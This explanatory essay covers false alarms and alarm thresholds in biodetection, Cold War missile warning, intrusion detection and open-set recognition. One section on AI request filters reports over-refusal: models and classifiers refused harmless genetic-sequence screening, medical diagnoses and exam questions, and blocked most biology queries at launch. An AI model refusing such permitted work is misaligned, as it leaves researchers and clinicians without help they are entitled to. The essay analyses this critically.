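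GAO did not analyse whether the changes caused the fall, and it noted that earlier counts had varied widely for no known reason. Still, the count had never been below four in the previous ten years, so two years at zero are hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear how the changes affected the chance of missing an attack. Testers cannot release live anthrax over a city to find out, and GAO concluded in 2015 that DHS lacked reliable information on what the system could detect. DHS now describes the system as highly sensitive and specific, citing independent tests by defence institutions and national laboratories.

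The improvement may not last, because the amount of DNA that seems unique to a pathogen shrinks as biologists discover more of its relatives. Wagner, Birdsell and colleagues (2022) call this "signature erosion" in *Genomic characterization of Francisella tularensis and other diverse Francisella species*. They counted only six gene sequences that were common to all *F. tularensis* and still unique to it. They also developed a way to capture and sequence *Francisella* DNA to identify the species in a sample, and applied it to 43 air filters collected in Houston and Miami in 2018.

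### When is a correct detection a false alarm?

DHS has long denied that the BioWatch results were false positives, because the tests had found the DNA they were built to find. Garza compared the system to a home smoke detector, which goes off for burnt toast as well as for a fire, and said that experts must interpret the result. But *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2011) argues that a detection without an attack is a false positive for the officials who have to respond.

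DHS is right that the laboratory's task is to find certain DNA on a filter, but a health officer needs to know whether somebody released a pathogen. The smoke detector comparison is also generous, because burnt toast gives off real smoke, whereas most of the *Francisella* results apparently came from bacteria that were not the pathogen.

Some officials told the committee that they would be unlikely to hand out medicines on a BioWatch result alone and would wait for patients to appear. This is reasonable given BioWatch's record, but it gives up the early start that the system is meant to provide. Officials can't simply ignore faint results either. The committee pointed out that a trace at one sampler may mean a much larger amount elsewhere, and the infectious dose of tularaemia may be fewer than ten organisms, according to *Perspective on Improving Environmental Monitoring of Biothreats*.

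Houston's experience was better. David Persse, the city's public health authority, told CIDRAP News that the laboratory gave him a number he could compare with the city's earlier detections. He worried that a proposed automatic detector would report only positive or negative. With a local record of harmless results, officials can estimate how often harmless causes produce a reading of a given size, but only if the detector reports the size.

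### RYaN and Able Archer 83

In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence watched Western governments and armed forces for signs that they were preparing to attack. This effort was called Operation RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In a 1990 report published by the National Security Archive, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack at a vulnerable moment, and that this fear might compel them to consider striking first as soon as they saw preparations. The Soviets also had a computer program, created in 1979, that estimated the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators, according to Warrior Maven's *1983 American provocations drove the world closer to nuclear war*.

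Before a nuclear attack, governments would probably consult each other about releasing weapons, forces would move to higher alert and crews would load warheads. Military exercises rehearse these same steps. Political tension and economic disruption have an even wider range of harmless causes. Many of these indicators therefore have modest likelihood ratios, and the ratios fall further as exercises become more realistic.

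Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, was more realistic than earlier exercises. It used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, including consultations with groups in Washington and London. Participants several times mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes". The National Security Archive finds that these differences matched indicators on the official Soviet list. According to the board's report, the exercise also simulated moving forces from normal readiness to General Alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

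One exercise produced all of these signs, so they were not independent. An analyst who adds up a separate score for each sign counts the same exercise several times, much as BioWatch's second round of tests could count the same harmless bacterium again. It is unclear whether the Soviet program made this mistake. A better sign would have been a step that an attack requires and an exercise leaves out, such as loading live warheads, but an observer outside the fence could hardly tell those from good dummies.

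Historians disagree about how alarmed Moscow was. Some consider Able Archer the closest the world had come to nuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis, while others dispute that it nearly led to war. The advisory board wrote that the United States may have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", as quoted in Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. The board also warned against assuming that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a CIA paper adds that those leaders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941.

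John McMahon, the acting CIA director, suggested in early 1984 that Soviet leaders might be using the tension to mobilise their own population. That March, President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the Soviet fear was real or propaganda. The National Security Archive (2014) says it was both.

American analysts thus had to judge signs of Soviet fear, some of which were better than others. Propaganda could explain frightened speeches, but it is a poorer explanation for the board's evidence that parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. In June 1984 the CIA's director told Reagan that a "stunning array of indicators" made the fear look more genuine. But a precautionary alert does not prove that leaders expected an attack. The evidence for real military concern is good, while the evidence that Moscow came close to striking first is much weaker. During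 the exercise, American officers saw the Soviet measures and chose not to respond in kind. The board thought this fortunate, since a response would have given Moscow another sign to worry about.

### Filters on requests to AI models

Companies that run AI models use filters to catch requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These filters are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what a user asks and what the main model answers. The evidence of a user's intentions is largely text, and a researcher and an attacker can write the same text. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. A question about growing a pathogen or isolating a toxin is therefore a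 weak sign of hostility.

Published rates of wrongly refused requests vary greatly with the requests that researchers test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Anthropic's classifiers on chemistry questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The classifiers blocked 3.4 percent of the questions, in addition to those the model itself refused. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave several models a screening task with 100 harmless genetic sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the stand-ins, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet 5 was thus only about 1.5 times as likely to refuse a stand-in as a harmless sequence, and Opus 4.8 about 3.9 times, so a refusal was weak evidence that a sequence was dangerous. Because screening is defensive work, refusing even a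 toxin stand-in obstructed a legitimate task.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately broad filters. They covered most requests about biology and chemistry, and according to the August account, they blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic reported at launch that the filters acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about biology, so a biologist could trigger the filters constantly without raising it much.

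*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused to diagnose standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and to answer ordinary medical exam questions. These requests looked nothing like the misuse that Anthropic had described. The study could not establish which safeguard was responsible, partly because a refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately across sixteen configurations and found that refusals differed between companies and between repeated runs.

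### Refusing or switching to a weaker model

When Fable 5's filters flag a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model and tells the user. That model was Opus 4.8 at first, and by August it was Opus 5 for biology requests. Anthropic argues that an answer from a good model is far better than a refusal. Switching models makes each false alarm less disruptive, so the company can use a broader filter. The switch protects against misuse only if the weaker model cannot give an attacker much dangerous help, and Anthropic says Opus 5 cannot give as much as Fable 5.

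Users also need to know when a switch happens, or they may mistake the weaker model's answer for the stronger one's. Anthropic at first hid its safeguard on the development of advanced AI models. It reasoned that because users could not probe a hidden filter, the filter could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. It soon replaced this safeguard with a visible switch and called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces. Users can now also choose to have a flagged conversation pause instead of continuing on a weaker model.

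Anthropic argues that so many errors are acceptable because blocking a biology question is a nuisance, while helping with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and capable attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The company also argues that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it improved the filter, which would have kept everyone else from using the model. This is a good argument for a broad filter at launch, though biologists bore most of the burden. It is a weaker argument for keeping the filter broad once a narrower one works.

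Anthropic had a narrower filter working within about two months. It rewrote the rules that define blocked and permitted content, described harmless uses in detail with help from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. Its own tests showed about 85 percent fewer biology-related switches, while the filter still generally caught harmful and professional dual-use requests. Much of the gain seems to have come from a better list of harmless causes. For cybersecurity, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions per session. It also quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

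Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked in August, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Better wording of the rules can do little to fix this, because a legitimate request and a hostile one may be identical. Anthropic has therefore turned to a different sign, the identity of the person asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several models with looser biology safeguards. An attacker can copy a researcher's question more easily than fake a verified position at a laboratory, although an attacker who already works at one would pass verification.

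## Setting the alarm threshold and requiring confirmation

A detector that looks for good signs of an attack still needs a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before it raises an alarm. The right threshold depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm false alarms and missed attacks do.

### The threshold rule

A detector that raises an alarm risks a false alarm, and one that stays silent risks a miss. An alarm is worth raising when silence has the higher expected cost:

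P(hostile, given the observation) × cost of a miss > P(harmless, given the observation) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a cause after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the chance that it would produce the observation. Substituting this on both sides gives:

P(hostile) × P(observation, if hostile) × cost of a miss > P(harmless) × P(observation, if harmless) × cost of a false alarm

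Rearranging this in terms of the likelihood ratio gives the rule:

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × P(harmless)) / (cost of a miss × P(hostile))

If one radar track in a million is hostile, and a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, raising an alarm is justified only when the likelihood ratio of hostile to harmless exceeds about 100.

Here, the harm from a miss means the harm that an alarm would have prevented. An alarm that comes too late for anyone to act on prevents none. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response, so one detector needs several thresholds, with more drastic responses requiring stronger evidence.

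A political crisis makes an attack more likely, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a crisis can also make a false alarm more dangerous, because a frightened opponent may see bombers taking off and respond. A commander who accounts for the higher chance of attack but not the greater danger of a false alarm will set the threshold too low.

### An invented example

This example uses invented figures. A warning system follows a million harmless tracks a year, all of familiar kinds, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off an alarm. Then a new kind of harmless flight adds 5,000 tracks a year. These tracks look more like missiles than the familiar ones do, and each has a 2 percent chance of setting off an alarm. Attacks occur once a century on average, and the system detects 99 percent of them.

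| | Before the new flights | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tracks a year | 1,000,000 | 1,005,000 |
| False alarms a year | 1 | 101 |
| Real alarms a year | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 0.01% |
| How many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be for a response to be worthwhile | about 100 | about 10,000 |

The new flights make up 0.5 percent of the traffic but cause 99 percent of the false alarms. The system's average error rate still looks excellent, because it raises no alarm for 99.99 percent of harmless tracks. A test on familiar traffic alone would give an error rate of one in a million and miss the problem.

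The last row of the table, which comes from the threshold rule, is useful because nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a nuclear war. Staff can instead work out the cost ratio their present threshold implies and ask whether they believe it. A response that made sense when one alarm in 100 was real may be reckless when only one in 10,000 is.

Raising the threshold for every track would remove many of the new false alarms, but it would also miss some attacks, because the new flights resemble them. Recognising the new flights would be better. If advance notices let staff explain 95 of the 100 extra alarms, the yearly total falls to six, and the system still detects as many attacks as before unless an attacker uses a notice to pass as a harmless flight.

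### Base rates in intrusion detection

Computer security has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so that 20 records in a million were hostile. He then calculated what share of alarms would be real:

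| Hostile records detected | Harmless records that set off an alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Detecting nearly a third fewer intrusions only slightly lowers the share of alarms that are real, but a hundredfold rise in the false alarm rate makes almost every alarm false. Harmless records are so numerous that the false alarm rate largely determines that share. Axelsson expected the problem to grow because faster computers would produce more records, while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

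He believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. He offered no measurements of this, though it fits what health officials said about BioWatch, that they would wait for patients to appear before acting on a result. He advised designers to leave out any rule with even a remote chance of reacting to harmless activity, including activity unknown when they wrote the rule. Designers cannot fully follow this advice because they cannot check a rule against activity that does not yet exist. The advice still favours narrow rules, which miss more variations of an attack.

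Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were subjective. They are also optimistic for many detectors because they assume two attacks a day, a very high base rate compared with that of missile warning.

A detector's users can also change how they respond to its signals. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes policies based on waiting times. Missile-warning staff can wait only minutes, so they respond in stages.

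### Counts of missile-warning conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report for the US Senate, describes three kinds of conference call between American command posts. In a missile display conference, duty officers assess what the sensors have detected. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and begins steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brings in the president, but none is known to have been held.

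NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 separate routine display conferences from those that dealt with possible threats. The routine ones followed either changes to the sensors or detections that were neither threatening nor ambiguous.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
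| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

There was one threat assessment conference for about every 170 possible threats. The number of possible threats rose sixfold in six years, but the United States had added more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The rise therefore does not show that the sensors became less reliable. Comparable figures for later years are not public.

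A threat assessment conference in June 1978 lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer error in PARCS, a radar that detects missiles late in their flight. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, wrote in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence. Satellites and other radars should have detected a real attack first.

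Two of the four conferences in 1979 and 1980 came from computer faults, and the other two came from real objects. One was the falling rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar mistook for a missile. The other came in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Launches from there were not unusual, but Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one missile seemed able to reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected a missile, but staff still had to work out where it was going.

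### Strategic and theatre warning

In September 2011 US Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces, issued a missile warning instruction called SI 534-16. It released a partly blacked-out copy in 2018, and a newer instruction may have replaced it. The instruction divides warning into three tasks, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). Detection means picking out a launch or nuclear explosion from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means deciding whether the event is a threat, and notification means telling the command centres. Staff can adjust the balance between performing these tasks and sending false reports, but according to the instruction the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

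The instruction sets different standards for two kinds of warning. Strategic warning of a missile attack goes to the president and other national leaders, and it must be fast, accurate and "unambiguous". Theatre warning goes to forces in a region, whom an enemy's shorter-range missiles may be able to reach within minutes. For these forces, commanders adopted a policy called "assured" warning, which favors the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports.

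The threshold rule supports this difference. A false theatre warning may send troops into a shelter for a few minutes, but without a warning they may die in the open. A false strategic warning could contribute to a nuclear war. However, theatre warning also guides missile defences and attacks on enemy forces, where a false report can do much more harm than sending troops to shelter needlessly.

Theatre and strategic warning use the same infrared satellites, but the satellites' control station sends the data for each over a separate network. An organisation can therefore set a different threshold for each. But a fault in the shared equipment can affect both. Hayes also fears that a mistake about a regional event could spread within minutes through a warning system that is now global and centralised.

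In peacetime, a theatre-warning operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action guards against accidental release but does little against a mistake of judgement, because an operator who believes a false missile is real will press the button again. The instruction classes an unreported missile as a "mission failure" and a report of a nonexistent missile as a "false report", which the operator must cancel at once. Operators could reasonably conclude from this that they should release a doubtful report.

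Hayes objects to the instruction's repeated demand for unambiguous information, because real information is usually degraded and a system built on the assumption that it isn't can mislead its users. The demand makes sense as a high threshold for what staff may tell the president, but it is unrealistic as a description of what sensors deliver, and the instruction contradicts it in a remark about false reports.

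### Dual phenomenology

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles should confirm an attack warning. In the American system, satellites first detect the infrared light of a missile's exhaust, and minutes later radars detect the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud can look like exhaust to a satellite, and the Moon can return a radar echo, but neither produces both signals.

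Requiring confirmation works very well against unrelated errors. Suppose satellites and radars together produce one false alarm a year, at random times. Suppose also that two alarms less than 27 minutes apart seem to confirm each other, since an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that a second false alarm follows the first within 27 minutes is about 0.00005. This would happen about once in 19,500 years.

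The calculation fails if one harmless cause sets off both sensors. The combined evidence is:

likelihood ratio of both signals = likelihood ratio of the infrared signal × likelihood ratio of the radar signal, given the infrared signal

A second sensor can expose an artefact such as glare, but it will also detect a real, harmless rocket. The last term is very large if glare is the only harmless explanation, because glare almost never comes with a matching radar track. It is close to 1 if the harmless explanation is a research rocket, because the radar will detect a rocket about as reliably as a missile.

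In the invented example, suppose that the one familiar false alarm is an artefact and the 100 new ones come from real flights. Requiring a second sensor removes the artefact but leaves the other 100, so the chance that an alarm is genuine stays at about 0.01 percent. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 and the Soviet training missiles of 1980 were also real, so more proof that they existed would not have helped staff, who needed evidence of where the rocket and missiles were going and why.

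SI 534-16 calls it "stereo coverage" when two satellites view the same launch from different angles. This helps staff locate the missile and work out its path, and the second angle can expose some reflections. It does not provide dual phenomenology, because both satellites detect infrared light, and a harmless source that emits strong infrared light of its own may be visible to both.

Requiring confirmation also causes more misses. If satellites detect 99 percent of attacks and radars independently detect 90 percent, only about 89 percent will be detected by both. Under SI 534-16, staff rate a sensor system "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, so up to a quarter of that area may lack one of the two sensors even when the rating is green. Hayes doubts that a system focused on ballistic missiles can give good warning of newer cruise missiles and drones.

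The two signals must also stay separate until they reach the people who use them. In June 1980, when a faulty chip at NORAD produced false missile counts, the other command posts could check them against data directly from the satellites and from radars built to detect submarine-launched missiles. For the other radars, they had only NORAD's analysis. NORAD could not see what it was sending them, and Hart and Goldwater report that engineers later added a display for this.

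Strategic Air Command also changed its threshold. Before the incident, its duty officer had orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of a missile attack. Afterward, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data. The bombers would start a little later in a real attack, but a fault confined to NORAD's messages would no longer be enough to send crews to their aircraft.

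### What confirmation costs in time

The main objection to waiting for a second sensor is that a missile may arrive first. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a model of how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to launch missiles. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the time leaders would have to decide before an incoming attack could disrupt a coordinated response. The best guesses, which come from an earlier study by Wallace and colleagues, are in minutes:

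| Country and apparent attack | After one kind of sensor | After two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | 20.25 | 15.25 |
| United States, submarine missiles | 3.25 | about 0 |
| Russia, land-based missiles | 16 | 11 |
| Russia, submarine missiles | about 0 | about 0 |

Confirmation uses up about five minutes of the time available for a decision about land-based missiles. In an apparent submarine attack on the United States, it can use up all of the available time.

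Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods and accept one in a crisis. They quote Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of these were enough for high confidence in an attack. If intelligence already suggested that war was likely, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore be enough to produce that confidence. In a crisis, NORAD might also count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

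Intelligence should affect the decision because it changes the probability of an attack. But news of a crisis cannot show whether a particular bright spot is a missile or a cloud, and clouds are just as common during a crisis. Treating intelligence as equal to a second sensor gives political tension the same weight as a matching radar track, which is usually far too much, especially when harmless military exercises also increase the tension.

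### The risk model of Barrett and colleagues

The model uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause an accident. In a calm period, a false alarm must reach the level of a threat assessment conference, move up to the level of a missile attack conference, and then persuade leaders to launch. In simplified form:

yearly rate of mistaken launches = serious false alarms a year × P(the alarm reaches leaders) × P(leaders launch)

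Barrett and colleagues add similar paths for crises and for nuclear terrorism that resembles an attack by the other country. They treat the alarms as random events with a constant average rate, which they estimate from the American conferences of 1977 to 1983. They assume that the Russian system behaves much like the American one.

No leader has launched missiles on a false alarm, so the model has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If it has failed to happen in *n* cases, Barrett and colleagues represent its probability *p* by this distribution:

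f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The average of this distribution is 1/(n + 2). For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues count one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch. For crises they count none, which gives one in two. These high figures come almost entirely from the lack of cases, and it is doubtful that the 1995 alarm reached President Yeltsin. They acknowledge that the weakness of their method may be most obvious here.

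In the June 2013 preprint, the estimated chance of a mistaken launch each year averages 2 percent, with a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. The 37 years without such a war do little to narrow the range, since Barrett and colleagues calculate that they would justify rejecting only an estimate above 8 percent a year at the usual 95 percent level.

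In the model, cutting the rate of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than one would expect. Fewer past alarms mean fewer examples of staff correctly stopping one, which raises the estimated chance that the next alarm will reach leaders. This effect comes from the estimation method and is no reason to tolerate false alarms.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting war. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, because leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. If both kept their forces at a lower alert level half the time, it would fall to 0.5 percent, but this result follows almost directly from the assumption that forces on lower alert would not launch in response to a false alarm. The benefit of extra time is better supported, since staff have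 usually resolved false alarms within minutes.

### Human review under time pressure

Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had made the system work in June 1980. Officers rejected the false missile counts because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern expected of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect other malfunctions and to rely on "human safeguards".

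The record partly supports Brown. Staff correctly rejected all six serious false alarms from 1977 to 1983, but none occurred during a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba in 1962. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan of Stanford University argues that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought false alerts were common and complained of "complacency" in handling them. Rejecting six false alarms also doesn't show that the same people would recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have dealt with an attack that followed a burst of erroneous data.

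Reviewing an alarm does not always stop the response, either. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference automatically triggered takeoff preparations for the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was wrong.

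Some reviewers had very little time. During the Mount Hebo alarm in October 1979, Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The next month he woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, recalled Brzezinski's account of that night in his memoirs. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from calling the president when Odom reported that other warning systems showed no launches. If the account is accurate, Brzezinski changed his mind because independent evidence arrived in time, and having a person in the chain would have been little protection without that evidence.

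Checklists help people act under such stress, but Hart and Goldwater doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario. Harmless activity that no one has seen before won't be on the list. Reviewers therefore need to see the separate sensor readings as well as the computer's conclusion, and they need time to ask someone who may know of a harmless cause.

### AI in nuclear warning

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves room for AI in the earlier steps of detection, discrimination and notification, which determine what the humans believe when they decide. Writing in July 2026, Hayes assumes that various AI applications already supplement the American warning system, but he gives no details.

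The first argument for AI is the amount of data. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the warning satellites, but hundreds may fly in a day during a war. Software that compares each detection with satellite orbits, solar activity and announced launches could find a harmless explanation faster than a tired officer, and could apply the same standard at any hour. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm a detection can use up all of a leader's time, so saving even two minutes would be valuable.

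Opponents can point out that there has never been a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so developers must train and test their software on simulated ones. Their examples of harmless activity come from the past, which makes the software least dependable when something new appears. It may then give a wrong answer with high confidence, and an officer with four minutes left may be reluctant to overrule it. Merging satellite and radar data in one AI model could also undermine dual phenomenology, because a single error in the model could distort the evidence from both. Leaders might not use the saved time to think either, since military planners might expect a faster response.

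The case for using AI is strongest for suggesting harmless causes that staff can check, such as a particular satellite or a published launch notice. It is much weaker for confirming an attack, since nobody can test that judgement on real examples and an error could be irreversible. Looking for harmless causes also carries some risk, because an attacker could imitate one and delay the response. Staff should therefore receive the satellite and radar readings separately, so they can notice when the AI's explanation does not fit.

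## Building a detector that can answer "unknown"

Changing a threshold changes how much evidence a detector needs to raise an alarm, but the detector can still answer only "hostile" or "harmless". Engineers can add a third answer, "unknown", for activity unlike anything in the training data. This requires a measure of how unfamiliar an observation is, which an ordinary classifier does not provide.

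### Why ordinary classifiers are confident about unfamiliar things

A classifier computes a score for each class it knows. Most neural networks then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

P(class j) = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score of i) over all known classes i

These probabilities always add up to 1, so the known classes share all of the probability even when the input belongs to none of them. *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (Hassen and Chan, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs and then receives a picture of a fox, which it has to label "cat" or "dog". A probability of 99 percent for "dog" means only that "dog" fits much better than "cat", and both may fit badly.

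Many classifiers also become more confident the further an input lies from the boundary between classes (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021, *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*). An input far beyond all the training examples can therefore get the highest confidence.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a common type of neural network. Such a network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes the class scores in each region with its own linear formula. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, one class's score almost always grows faster along the line than the others, so its probability approaches 100 percent.

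The proof needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. But confidence can be misleading for images too. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained to read handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91 percent when given random noise.

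### An example with rocket altitudes

Suppose a warning system classifies rockets only by their peak altitude *h*. Its engineers fit a logistic curve, the two-class version of softmax, to past flights:

P(hostile) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h − 750) / 100))

The classifier gives a 50 percent probability that a rocket is hostile at the midpoint of 750 km. If a new kind of harmless research rocket climbs to 1,450 km, it is 700 km above the midpoint, or seven times the 100 km scale, so the classifier gives a 99.9 percent probability that it is hostile.

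A distance rule instead assigns a rocket to the class with the nearest average, measured in that class's standard deviations, and labels it "unknown" if every average is more than three standard deviations away. Suppose that past missiles reached 1,200 km on average, with a standard deviation of 80 km, and that past research rockets reached 300 km, with a standard deviation of 100 km. The new rocket is 3.1 standard deviations above the missile average and even further above the research-rocket average, so the rule labels it "unknown". If the missiles' standard deviation were 150 km, the new rocket would be only 1.7 standard deviations above their average, and the rule would label it hostile.

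| Peak altitude | Logistic classifier: probability of hostile | Distance rule, missile spread 80 km | Distance rule, missile spread 150 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 1.1% | harmless | harmless |
| 700 km | 38% | unknown | unknown |
| 1,200 km | 98.9% | hostile | hostile |
| 1,400 km | 99.8% | hostile | hostile |
| 1,450 km | 99.9% | unknown | hostile |
| 3,000 km | almost 100% | unknown | unknown |

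The distance rule gives a sensible answer for the rocket at 3,000 km, but at 1,450 km any missile spread above about 83 km changes its answer from "unknown" to "hostile". If the engineers estimated the spread from 30 flights, their estimate would typically be off by about 10 km, so chance could decide the result. The row for 1,400 km is also discouraging, because that was the planned height of CAPER, the harmless rocket that Norway launched in 1999.

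An older remedy lets a classifier decline to answer when its probabilities are close together. If the logistic classifier declined whenever the probability of hostile was between 10 and 90 percent, it would decline for altitudes from about 530 to 970 km, but it would still label the new rocket hostile. This rule helps when an input could belong to either of two known classes, but it does not detect an input that belongs to neither.

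### Open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a system must classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from classes it was never trained on. Out-of-distribution detection is the related task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), the two tasks are nearly the same when the out-of-distribution detector must also classify the familiar inputs.

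*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of class by whether the designers have training examples of the class and whether they have other information about it. The last column of the table below applies this distinction to missile warning.

| Kind of class | What the designers have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Labelled examples | Missiles and small research rockets from past flights |
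| Known unknown | Examples labelled only as "none of these" | Assorted meteors and radar clutter |
| Unknown known | No examples, but a description | A new rocket whose launch notice gives its height and stages |
| Unknown unknown | Neither | The Moon, for the Thule radar in 1960 |

Harmless new activity can be either an unknown known or an unknown unknown. A good launch notice turns an unknown unknown into an unknown known, which is much easier to handle.

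Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They call the region far from all known examples "open space", where a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known class. If f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises a class and 0 elsewhere, the open-space risk is:

R_O(f) = ∫ f(x) dx over open space / ∫ f(x) dx over a large region that contains both open space and the known examples

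Open-space risk is the share of the territory claimed for a class that lies far from any evidence. In the altitude example, the logistic classifier labels everything above 750 km hostile. If the region ends at 3,000 km, that territory spans 2,250 km. Only the 480 km from 960 to 1,440 km lies within three 80 km spreads of the missile average, so the open-space risk is about 79 percent.

A system that always answered "unknown" would have no open-space risk, but it would be useless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the function *f* that minimises a sum:

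R_O(f) + λ × (error on the training data)

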